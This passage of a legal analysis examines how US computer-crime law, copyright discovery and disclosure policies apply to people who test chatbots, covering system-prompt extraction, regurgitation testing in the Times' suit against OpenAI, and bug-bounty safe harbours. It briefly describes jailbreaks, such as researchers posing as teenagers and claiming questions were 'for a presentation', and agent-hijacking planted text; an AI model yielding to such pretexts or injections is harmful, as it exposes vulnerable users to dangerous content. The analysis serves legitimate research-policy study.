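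Extracting text usually causes no damage. After a tester copies a system prompt, the vendor still has it, unaltered, and the chatbot still works. Pathway Medical cited a 2022 ruling in the airline Ryanair's Delaware suit against Booking Holdings, a travel company. The court described damage as slowdowns, crashes and other disruptions, or the alteration or deletion of data. A federal trial court in Washington State had taken a wider view in *Shurgard Storage Centers v. Safeguard Self Storage* (2000), holding that copying trade secrets could impair the "integrity" of information even if the originals stayed the same. That reading is not generally accepted, and it fits poorly with the Supreme Court's later emphasis on harm to computers and data.

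In an ordinary chat, a jailbreak affects only one conversation. The model's parameters do not change, and the next customer gets the same chatbot as before. This counts against an argument a vendor might make, that a jailbreak impairs the chatbot itself because it stops the safeguards from working.

OpenEvidence's claim did not describe this kind of impairment. It alleged "damage" of $5,000 or more under § 1030(a)(5)(A), citing the cost of its countermeasures and the customers it had lost to Pathway. Under the CFAA, the cost of the countermeasures is at most loss, and the customers' departure is probably neither loss nor damage.

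### Sixty hours of engineers' time

The CFAA defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim". Its examples include the costs of responding to an offence, assessing the damage, and restoring a system to its earlier condition. Lost revenue counts only if it results from an interruption of service. A private plaintiff can therefore sue over loss without showing damage, if the loss meets the $5,000 threshold.

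Suppose a vendor discovers that a tester has extracted its system prompt, and its engineers spend 60 hours blocking her, at $100 an hour. This work costs $6,000, but the vendor meets the threshold only if a court accepts at least $5,000 of it as loss.

The vendor can cite *Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook had suffered a loss because its employees spent many hours, worth more than $5,000, analysing, investigating and responding to Power's actions. It makes little difference that the vendor would have paid its salaried engineers anyway, because the Ninth Circuit rejected that objection in *United States v. Middleton* (2000), a prosecution of a former employee who had deleted an internet provider's databases.

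Like Pathway Medical, the tester can cite *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court said that the definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms", such as the corruption of files. Blocking a person who has corrupted nothing looks more like a business decision. But the Court made this remark to support its reading of "exceeds authorized access", and did not have to decide which costs count as loss. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022), a legal article about lawsuits against security researchers, found that lower courts largely kept their existing readings of "loss", and only those that already read it narrowly followed the remark.

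The tester could also rely on the word "reasonable". Closing one account takes minutes, so the vendor would have to explain why the other 59 hours or so were needed. OpenEvidence had an explanation, since it alleged that Pathway had returned after the warning letter and might have had accounts that OpenEvidence could not identify. A vendor would find it harder to make that argument about a tester who reported the flaw under her own name and then stopped.

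It therefore matters what the engineers did with their time. The table divides the 60 hours into four tasks, using invented figures.

| Task | Hours | Cost | Is it loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the tester altered anything or reached other customers' data | 12 | $1,200 | Very probably, as a damage assessment |
| Working out who she was and what she wanted | 12 | $1,200 | Yes on a broad reading, doubtful on a narrow one |
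| Closing her account and blocking new ones | 12 | $1,200 | Yes on a broad reading, doubtful on a narrow one |
| Changing the filter so that her prompts stop working | 24 | $2,400 | Disputed |

If the court rejects any of these tasks, the total falls below $5,000 and the suit fails, unless the vendor can show another of the listed harms. Judges enforce the threshold. In Ryanair's suit against Booking.com, a jury found a CFAA violation in 2024 and put the loss at exactly $5,000. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved that much loss.

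### Repairs and bad publicity

Pfefferkorn worries most about the last row of the table. She argues that once a vendor has spent $5,000 fixing a vulnerability, it can sue the researcher who reported it, because even courts that read "loss" narrowly count the cost of such repairs. A researcher who did no harm can then face a lawsuit because the vendor acted on the report.

The problem could be worse for chatbots, because engineers may have to retrain a model or rebuild a filter and then test it again, which can easily cost more than $5,000. The vendor is likely to spend more on a more serious flaw, so reporting a serious flaw exposes a tester to a larger claim than reporting a trivial one. A tester who tells nobody may cause no repair costs.

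Testers can reply that the statute refers to restoring a system to its condition before the offence, and that the chatbot already had the flaw before the test, so removing the flaw improves the chatbot beyond that condition. In *Middleton* the Ninth Circuit drew a similar line when it approved an instruction that let jurors count the cost of "resecuring" a computer. It understood the word to mean making the computer as secure as it had been before, but no more secure. The vendor can answer that restoration is only one example of loss, and that fixing the flaw is also part of "responding to an offense".

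Pfefferkorn proposes amending the CFAA so that the cost of fixing a vulnerability could not meet the $5,000 threshold by itself. She would also let courts order plaintiffs whose losses fall short to pay the defendant's legal fees. A researcher who crashed a hospital's system would still be liable under her proposal, because the hospital would have other losses to claim.

Bad publicity is a much weaker basis for a suit. Suppose a newspaper reports the tester's findings and 200 customers cancel subscriptions that cost $30 a month. The vendor loses $6,000 a month, but not through an interruption of service, because the chatbot never stopped working. X Corp. had similar trouble proving loss when it sued a campaign group over critical research. OpenEvidence would have faced the same problem over the customers it said Pathway had taken. Where a plaintiff relies only on the $5,000 threshold, § 1030(g)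 limits compensation to economic damages, so the plaintiff can recover nothing for embarrassment.

### When a violation becomes a felony

Under federal law, a crime is a felony if its maximum sentence is more than one year in prison. In drawing this line, the CFAA applies a $5,000 threshold to the value of the information when the offence is obtaining information, and to the victim's loss when the offence is causing damage.

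| First offence | Maximum as a misdemeanour | When it becomes a felony |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2) | 1 year | 5 years if done for commercial advantage or private financial gain, to further another crime or a tort, or if the information is worth more than $5,000 |
| Intentionally causing damage by a transmission, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | 1 year | 10 years if it causes a listed harm, such as a loss of at least $5,000 |
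| Recklessly causing damage through unauthorised access, § 1030(a)(5)(B) | 1 year | 5 years if it causes a listed harm |
| Causing damage and loss through unauthorised access, § 1030(a)(5)(C) | 1 year | Only after an earlier conviction |

A drug's dose is worth almost nothing if it is printed on the leaflet in the packet. A system prompt is harder to value. OpenEvidence called its system prompt a "crown jewel", while Pathway Medical pointed out that Anthropic publishes its own. Motive may matter more than value. Prosecutors could easily argue that a company studying a competitor's product was seeking commercial advantage, and they might make a similar argument about a tester who hoped for a reward. A university researcher with no financial stake would be in a better position.

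The listed harms also include physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and the actual or potential impairment of someone's medical diagnosis or treatment, none of which requires a minimum financial loss. A tester who planted a false dosage where a medical chatbot would repeat it to doctors could therefore face a felony charge or a private suit, even if the vendor corrected the entry in ten minutes.

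Prosecutors, unlike private plaintiffs, can also rely on damage to ten or more computers within a year, whatever it cost, and can add up losses from related conduct that affected several computers. If a tester tried the same damaging attack on three vendors and each spent $2,000 responding, no vendor would have reached $5,000 on its own, but the government could count $6,000.

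## Testing a chatbot to gather evidence

OpenEvidence sued over prompts that other companies had allegedly sent to its chatbot. In several copyright lawsuits, the plaintiffs sent the prompts themselves and offer the chatbot's answers as evidence against the vendor. Journalists and watchdog groups similarly test chatbots to prove publicly what the vendor may deny.

The best-known dispute over such testing began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Its complaint included Exhibit J, a set of 100 examples in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reproduced passages from Times articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products, and that getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI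 Alive* (2025), OpenAI accused the Times of exploiting a bug with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" and said it had used the product only to look for evidence of copying.

Calling the testing a "hack" combines three separate questions: whether the testing was lawful, what the answers prove about the model, and what they prove about how people normally use ChatGPT. A lawful test can still reveal little about normal use.

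### Was the testing lawful?

OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking the CFAA or any other anti-hacking law. It cited only its own terms of use, and a breach of those is a weak basis for a claim of unauthorised access. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI no longer mentions hacking but accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation". (Regurgitation is the industry's word for a model reproducing its training text.) It still calls this a misuse of its products. But OpenAI's own expert witness later used what the company calls "adversarial" prompts to try to extract articles, so OpenAI is unlikely to object to the technique itself.

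Courts dealt with online evidence-gathering before chatbots were common. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to test job sites for discrimination, for example by race or sex, by creating fictitious job seekers and comparing how the sites treated them. The sites' terms prohibited false profiles, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to protect them from prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates held that breaking a public website's terms in this way was not a crime under the CFAA. He worried that the government's reading of the law would turn each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction".

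A tester could use the same method on a chatbot by using two accounts that differ only in the user's name to ask it for salary advice. The profiles have to be false because two real people would differ in too many other ways. *Sandvig* is a trial court decision and does not bind other judges, but the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Van Buren* a year later supports it.

In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, published reports accusing X, formerly Twitter, of tolerating hate speech. It had used software to collect posts from X and had used another organisation's login to a commercial tool for analysing social media. X sued for breach of contract and under the CFAA, among other claims, and blamed the group's research for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

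A federal judge in California dismissed the lawsuit in March 2024. X's CFAA claim failed because X had not alleged the technological loss that the judge thought the statute required. On the contract claim, he concluded that X was really seeking damages for what the group had published. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had filed a brief arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover damages that come only from harm to their reputation, as its *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains. X appealed, and EFF and other groups urged the appeals court to uphold the dismissal.

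The reasoning in *X Corp.* would help a watchdog whose report on a chatbot led customers to leave the vendor. The watchdog's evidence would differ from CCDH's, though, because CCDH collected posts that other people had already written, whereas a chatbot's answer exists only because the tester asked for it. A vendor can therefore argue that the tester created the problem.

### What a rare answer proves about the model

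A single long passage of an article, reproduced word for word, is good evidence that the article was in the model's training data, even if the tester needed tens of thousands of attempts to get it. Repetition makes a rare output more likely to appear, but it cannot supply a text that the model never learned. Even if a model that had never seen the article could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous, its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be 0.5^100, or about one in 10^30. After 30,000 attempts, the chance would still be less than one in 10^25.

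A tester has to rule out that the chatbot copied the passage from the web. The Times gave the model the beginnings of articles, so only the words the model added count as evidence. Short matches are weaker evidence because they may be stock phrases or quotations from a public figure. A passage also does not show which copy of an article the model learned from. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that nearly all the articles also appeared on other public websites.

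In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors relied on ChatGPT's accurate summaries of their books, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). Such summaries are weaker evidence that a model was trained on the books than reproduced passages would be, because a model could have learned enough from reviews and study guides to write them.

Litigants can test a model more thoroughly than other outsiders, because a court can order the vendor to help. Expert witnesses for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, another publisher, used more than 250 million prompts, models that OpenAI had not released, and settings unavailable in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the experts extracted some text from less than 2.6% of the publishers' articles, and on average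 less than 4.4% of each of those articles.

OpenAI presents these figures as proof that regurgitation is rare, but they also show that its models memorised some of the publishers' text. Even a small share of the articles can be a large number, since 1% of the total reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* would be 108,000. An average can also be low even if the model reproduced a few articles almost in full.

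Failed attempts are harder to interpret, because a filter can block a passage that the model has memorised. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of ChatGPT's output from before the company introduced a filter against regurgitation, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Those records should be a better guide to what the models could reproduce than ChatGPT's later output.

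### What it proves about ordinary use

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule of American copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copy competes with the original. ChatGPT can compete with the Times by reproducing articles only if readers actually get articles from it, and a tester's success in extracting articles does not show that readers do so.

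In March 2025, a judge dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the allegations were not enough to establish infringement by third parties. Some of the publishers' examples came from their own investigators. The publishers amended their complaint, and the court later refused to dismiss the new version.

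In April, Judge Sidney Stein let similar claims by the news publishers against OpenAI go ahead. He relied on the examples supplied by the Times and the Daily News, together with "widely publicized" reports of infringement by users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). The Times alone had provided more than 100 pages. The ruling came too early in the case to settle whether the Times's prompts were contrived. Nearly a year later OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports. (OpenAI says that the court dismissed further claims in the case in August 2026.)

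The news publishers also wanted to see how real people used ChatGPT. PYMNTS reports that they asked for conversation records partly to counter the claim that their legal team had manipulated the chatbot. OpenAI offered to search the records itself for conversations involving the publishers. The court instead ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

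These conversations gave OpenAI its best evidence. Its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying among the 20 million, or about one in 830,000, and the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages OpenAI reports from these searches were 29 and 43 words. In a separate study, the expert sent plain prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. He then used more than 9,400 prompts, about 500 per article, to try to force the model to reproduce 19 articles, and recovered on average 2.3% of the text.

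OpenAI can fairly argue that a successful extraction shows how determined the tester was. The prompt contains the article's opening lines, so the tester may already have the article, and may discard hundreds of failures before keeping one success. No reader would do this to avoid paying for a subscription, least of all for a fragment of an old article. OpenAI also has a useful precedent in the litigation over Google's book search. The appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Stein decided for Google even though the authors' experts had extracted 16% of a book.

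Others have made the same point about contrived results. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports OpenAI's fair-use defence, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions". *Split decision* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, notes that an English court distinguished between what investigators got from an image generator and what its users did "in the wild".

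The rate of one in 830,000 is less reassuring than it looks, however, because it depends heavily on which conversations are counted, and most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about newspaper articles. OpenAI has said that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations have no connection with the publishers' allegations. Taken literally, that leaves about 2,000 relevant conversations. If all 24 cases of copying were among them, the rate in those conversations would be 1.2%. The expert's study of plain prompts is evidence against so high a rate, and suggests that the users who received copied text had asked for it in a more specific way.

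Even if each of OpenAI's billion or more weekly users had only one conversation, the rate in the sample would produce about 1,200 short copied passages a week. That figure does not measure harm to newspapers, and OpenAI's expert economist found no effect on visits to the publishers' websites.

The publishers also dispute the sample. In July 2026 the Times and the other publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026) in the case, asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it. They accused the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and of substituting millions of the records they had requested. OpenAI has said it resisted keeping deleted conversations to protect users' privacy. The deletions would bias the result if people who used ChatGPT to read articles for free were more likely than others to delete their conversations. OpenAI nevertheless relied on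 the sample in September, when both sides asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported then that he was expected to rule in the coming months. In November he accepted 56 briefs from outside parties, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

### Must a tester disclose the prompts that failed?

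Vendors sued over their chatbots' answers have demanded all the prompts that plaintiffs tried, including those that failed. Plaintiffs usually invoke the work-product rule, which lets a party withhold material it prepared for a lawsuit. The protection is nearly absolute for material that reveals a lawyer's thinking, but weaker for material that records facts.

In *Tremblay*, OpenAI demanded the results of tests the authors had run on its chatbot before suing. In June 2024 a magistrate judge ordered them to hand over all the results, including the failures, along with their account settings, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry Picking* (2024). In August the district judge disagreed. She held that because the authors' lawyers had written the prompts, the prompts revealed the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions" about how to question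 the chatbot, as Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains.

The court in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic at first followed *Tremblay*. The publishers, who accuse Anthropic of copying song lyrics, had already handed over about 4,659 prompts with Claude's answers. Anthropic asked for the rest, arguing that the publishers could not claim Claude readily produced lyrics if each success had required hundreds of attempts. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen denied the request in the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) because the publishers had so far used the prompts only as examples of infringement. She allowed Anthropic to ask again once it knew what the publishers meant to prove.

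In the same order, she told Anthropic to produce 5 million randomly chosen records of users' prompts and Claude's answers. The two sides expected about six records in 100,000 to concern song lyrics, so the sample would contain about 300. That would be enough to estimate the true share to within roughly 11%.

A random sample of Claude's records could also include prompts from the publishers' own investigators, making it less representative of ordinary use. Van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose how many of the 5 million records were theirs, according to the parties' *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). For another set of 15,000 records, she required them to count how many of their prompts had produced lyrics and how many had failed.

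In December 2025 she went further and ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt and answer from their investigators and client witnesses since the lawsuit began. The order covered prompts that lawyers had drafted for those people to use, but not the lawyers' own tests. The publishers planned to have witnesses testify that they had got lyrics from Claude even after Anthropic added safeguards, with prompts that "anyone could do". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that, in her view, that testimony raised the questions of what the failed prompts looked like, whether the investigators had jailbroken Claude, and whether ordinary users would type such prompts.

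She required only statistics for the tests that the publishers ran before they sued. If the publishers were "supplying the numerator", she wrote, Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". The publishers intended to use those tests mainly to show how easily Claude produced lyrics and that Anthropic had infringed wilfully, and she thought the wording of each failed prompt mattered less for those purposes.

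In June 2026, however, a court in Los Angeles refused to make Disney and other studios hand over test prompts to Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The studios had sued Midjourney, and it wanted the prompts they had left out of their complaints. Midjourney argued that the studios had given up any secrecy by typing the prompts into a service whose terms make them public by default. The court held that investigating before a lawsuit was not the kind of disclosure that ends their legal protection. It also thought a few unused prompts made no difference in a case about tens of millions of prompts from subscribers.

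Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, criticises the ruling and worries that it will make it harder to find out how much effort it took to get an infringing image, which many people consider relevant to fair use. The practical effect may be smaller than she fears, because prompts pass through the vendor's computers. As the court noted, nothing prevented Midjourney from looking up what the studios had typed. But a vendor can do this only if it can identify the testers' accounts and has kept the records.

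The rulings can be reconciled by looking at what the plaintiff wants to prove. A plaintiff who offers a few outputs as examples can usually keep failed attempts private, but one who wants to testify that such outputs are easy to get, or that safeguards do not work, must let the vendor see how often the attempts failed. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) therefore warns companies that testing an AI system for a lawsuit can become a "discovery trap".

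Journalists and watchdogs cannot count on the work-product rule, because they usually test in order to publish, not to sue. Many states protect journalists' unpublished material, but the rules vary, and a watchdog group may not qualify.

### A watchdog's test of ChatGPT

CCDH, the group that X had sued, tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend. In a larger test, the group used 60 prompts to collect 1,200 answers and classed 53% as harmful. OpenAI responded that it was still improving how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations.

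The result is strong evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards were easy to get past, since a 13-year-old could think of the same excuse. It does not mean that teenagers received harmful answers 53% of the time, because the researchers chose prompts on dangerous subjects and no one knows how many teenagers send similar ones. The figure also depends on what the group counted as harmful.

OpenAI responded to the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens partly with its own data, which the institute could not check. The Times, by contrast, could use its own experts to challenge OpenAI's figures because a court had ordered the company to produce 20 million conversations. A watchdog that is not in a lawsuit with a vendor has no comparable way to make the vendor share its records.

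## Good-faith research and promises not to sue or prosecute

The researchers who posed as 13-year-olds wanted to show that ChatGPT could harm teenagers, and the woman who asked for a drug's dose may have wanted to report a dangerous flaw. Neither motive is a defence under the CFAA, which has no exemption for research.

A tester with good intentions therefore needs legal protection. Only Congress can change what the CFAA forbids, but a vendor can permit the test or promise not to sue over it. The Justice Department can tell federal prosecutors not to bring charges, though the vendor could still sue.

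### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, promises not to take legal action against people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith and report them. It covers technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and systems, such as SQL injection. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with what the models' answers contain. Anthropic still welcomes reports of jailbreaks and gives an email address for them.

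Anthropic invites testers to report jailbreaks, but its promise not to sue covers only research that complies with a policy excluding jailbreaks. A tester could easily assume that the promise covers jailbreak research. If Anthropic sued her, she could reasonably argue that asking for such reports implied permission to look for jailbreaks, but a written promise would protect her better.

The promise has other weaknesses. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith, although it will generally presume good faith if she follows its guidelines. She must also comply with all applicable laws, so the promise may not protect her if her test violates the CFAA, even if that is the liability she is worried about.

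GitHub, which hosts software projects, avoids that circularity by stating that it considers research under its policy "authorized" for the purposes of the CFAA. Unlike a mere promise not to sue, which leaves prosecutors free to act, this wording should also help a researcher who is prosecuted, because the main offence requires a lack of authorisation.

Anthropic does not promise in its policy to keep researchers' accounts open. It also tells them not to reveal a vulnerability until it gives written notice, though it says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing.

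Anthropic runs a public bug bounty on HackerOne, which pays for reports of flaws. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. People who want to look for jailbreaks can apply to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement to join.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not qualify as conventional security bugs. It accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account suspensions and bans. It excludes jailbreaks, for example those that produce rude language or information that anyone can easily find with a search engine. OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

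The hijacking must work at least half the time. This requirement makes reports easier to check, but an attack that succeeds one time in ten can still do a lot of damage. If 1,000 people's agents read a page containing such an attack, about 100 of them would be hijacked.

The list includes ban evasion, and opening a second account after a ban is the conduct that most clearly exposes a tester to liability under the CFAA. A participant whom OpenAI has allowed to test its suspension system has permission, but someone who reads the list and evades bans without joining the programme may not.

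OpenAI makes no promise about lawsuits or accounts in its announcement. In early 2024, after seeing a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, the company had extended an existing legal promise to "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous. Like Anthropic, OpenAI handles some of the most sensitive jailbreaks privately. Its bounty for biological risks is open only to accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

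An ordinary customer who tests what either company's chatbot tells teenagers about dieting therefore falls outside the public programmes, unless OpenAI makes an exception.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies on its platform can adopt. Under the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company treats good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorised. It waives, on a limited basis, any terms of service that would interfere with the research, and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technological safeguards. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will, at her request, make known that she acted in good faith, provided it has the information.

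The statement covers testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include a jailbreak or a biased answer. The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results primarily to improve the security or safety of the system or its users. A researcher who withholds findings until the company pays may fall outside the definition, as may one who copies the system to build a competing product. The rivals that OpenEvidence sued would therefore have had difficulty using the statement as a defence.

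The promise covers only research that the tester reports to the company while its programme is active, so it does not protect a journalist who publishes without telling the company. It also binds only the company that makes it. A shop that rents its chatbot's model from another firm cannot give up that firm's right to sue.

The statement does not mention account suspensions either. The company has promised only to refrain from legal action, so it can still close a researcher's account, even though she could argue that it has no reason to once it has set aside the terms she broke.

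The guidance in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practice in security research. This is fairer than leaving the decision to the company, but it provides no neutral party to decide, so a serious dispute could still end up in court.

HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes, while companies have to opt in to the AI version. The announcement of the AI version listed Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense among HackerOne's customers, but named no company that had adopted it.

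The platform's record for an old Anthropic disclosure programme, which had stopped taking reports by May 2026, shows that the company had adopted the security version, but the entry for the AI version is blank. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic had not adopted the AI version, since it could have done so for another programme. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes.

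### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of the department's manual for prosecutors, states that a prosecutor "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, such research.

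To qualify, a researcher must enter the computer only to test for, investigate or fix a security weakness in good faith. She must carry out the work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of product or service, or of the people who use it.

The policy was still in effect in October 2026, when Johnson quoted it from the department's website, so President Trump's June 2026 order on CFAA enforcement evidently did not replace it.

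Other parts of the policy may matter more to chatbot testers, because they apply regardless of the defendant's motive. The department will charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into separate areas, such as files, folders, user accounts or databases. The defendant must also have been "unconditionally prohibited" from the area she entered, and must have known the facts that made her access unauthorised.

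Prosecutors also may not bring such a case solely because a customer broke an access restriction in the terms of a website open to the public. Sites with free or paid registration count as open if no person has to approve the registration, and most chatbot accounts fit that description. For these customers, the department has given up the argument, left open by the Supreme Court in footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, that a written rule can make access unauthorised. It has kept that argument for some other cases, such as when an employer puts a particular folder entirely off limits in writing. The junior employee who opens an unlocked "managers only" folder could therefore still face charges.

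It would be hard to charge the woman with the drug question under this policy. A refused answer does not resemble a file, a folder or somebody else's account, and a chatbot that refuses nine times in ten does not prohibit anything unconditionally. A prosecutor who accepted Kilovaty's theory could point out that the policy does not require an impenetrable barrier. It lists technology "intended (however unsuccessfully) to limit unauthorized access" as possible evidence of what a defendant knew, and a content filter might qualify. But that evidence would show only that she knew about a safeguard, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that she entered a closed area.

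A tester who gets another customer's order out of a chatbot is at greater risk of prosecution. The policy's example of a case suitable for prosecution is a person who is allowed to use only her own account on a web service but gets into someone else's. The tester would probably need the exception for research.

Under the policy, the department will not argue that breaking a vendor's terms automatically ended a user's permission, but it will treat the permission as over once the vendor has expressly revoked it and the user has received and understood the message. A cease-and-desist letter clearly revokes permission. An automated suspension notice might too, especially if it bars the user from opening another account.

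Some of the policy's general factors weigh against testers. Prosecutors are to consider whether deterrence is more important because the conduct involves "a new or expanding area of criminal activity" or a novel technique. Someone who invents a jailbreak could fit that description particularly well.

The conditions about separate areas do not apply to § 1030(a)(5)(A), the offence of intentionally causing damage by a transmission. The research exception appears to apply, but a tester who set out to crash a vendor's service could hardly claim to have tried to avoid harm.

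Federal prosecutors must follow the Justice Department's policy and consult its computer crime section before bringing charges. If the section advises against a charge of exceeding authorised access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office. A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, because it expressly creates no rights. The department can also change it without asking Congress.

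The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. Ahn and Contarino (2022), in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA*, warned within a week of the announcement that researchers might still face civil liability. A vendor that can prove the required harm can therefore sue over a test that the government has decided not to prosecute.

### Testers who are not looking for security flaws

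The research exception fits someone who finds that a planted instruction can empty a user's mailbox. It may also fit someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, since a jailbreak is arguably a vulnerability. But testers are not looking for a security flaw in any ordinary sense when they compare the salary advice a chatbot gives to men and women, ask about a private citizen to see whether it invents a criminal record, or check its output for copied newspaper articles.

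The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised this problem after the US Copyright Office decided in 2024 not to create an exemption for AI research under a separate law. It noted that legal protections and companies' disclosure policies generally don't cover researchers who test AI for discrimination, toxicity and copyright infringement. The Justice Department had recently announced that it was exploring CFAA protection for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne also asked the department how its policy applied to AI. Johnson reported that HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, was still saying in January 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

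The table applies the wording of three texts to four kinds of test. The entries are predictions for a tester who tries to avoid harm and reports what she finds.

| What the tester looks for | Research exception, Department of Justice | AI statement, HackerOne | Disclosure policy, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the vendor's website that exposes its database | Covered | Probably a matter for the older security statement | Covered |
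| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon | Arguable | Covered | Excluded, though Anthropic wants the report |
| Different salary advice for men and women | Doubtful | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Copied newspaper articles, as evidence for a lawsuit | Probably not covered | Doubtful, because the main purpose is not safety | Excluded |

The gap in the Justice Department's policy matters less for a tester who compares salary advice from her own accounts. She has at most broken the terms of use, and the policy does not allow prosecutors to charge her for that alone. She would need the research exception if she reached other people's data, continued after the vendor told her to stop, or faced a prosecutor who treated every refusal by the model as a denial of access.

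### State bills, federal proposals and the EU

A legislature could give researchers a right enforceable in court. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten bills in seven states, four of which have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large AI developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. They create no new offence for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

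That finding concerns people who use a chatbot to test another system, rather than to test the chatbot itself. Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks will refuse more questions from honest security researchers. Michigan's bill, for example, refers to any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the computer's owner agreed to it. The danger is indirect, since most of the bills cover only catastrophes that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

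Connecticut's law has the most useful wording because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack under that law, but a developer may still treat the test as misuse and refuse to help.

A state can exempt researchers from its own computer-crime statute but not from the CFAA, which is federal law.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. Pfefferkorn's narrower proposal would amend the CFAA to make it harder for vendors to sue over the cost of repairs, but would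 not exempt research from the statute.

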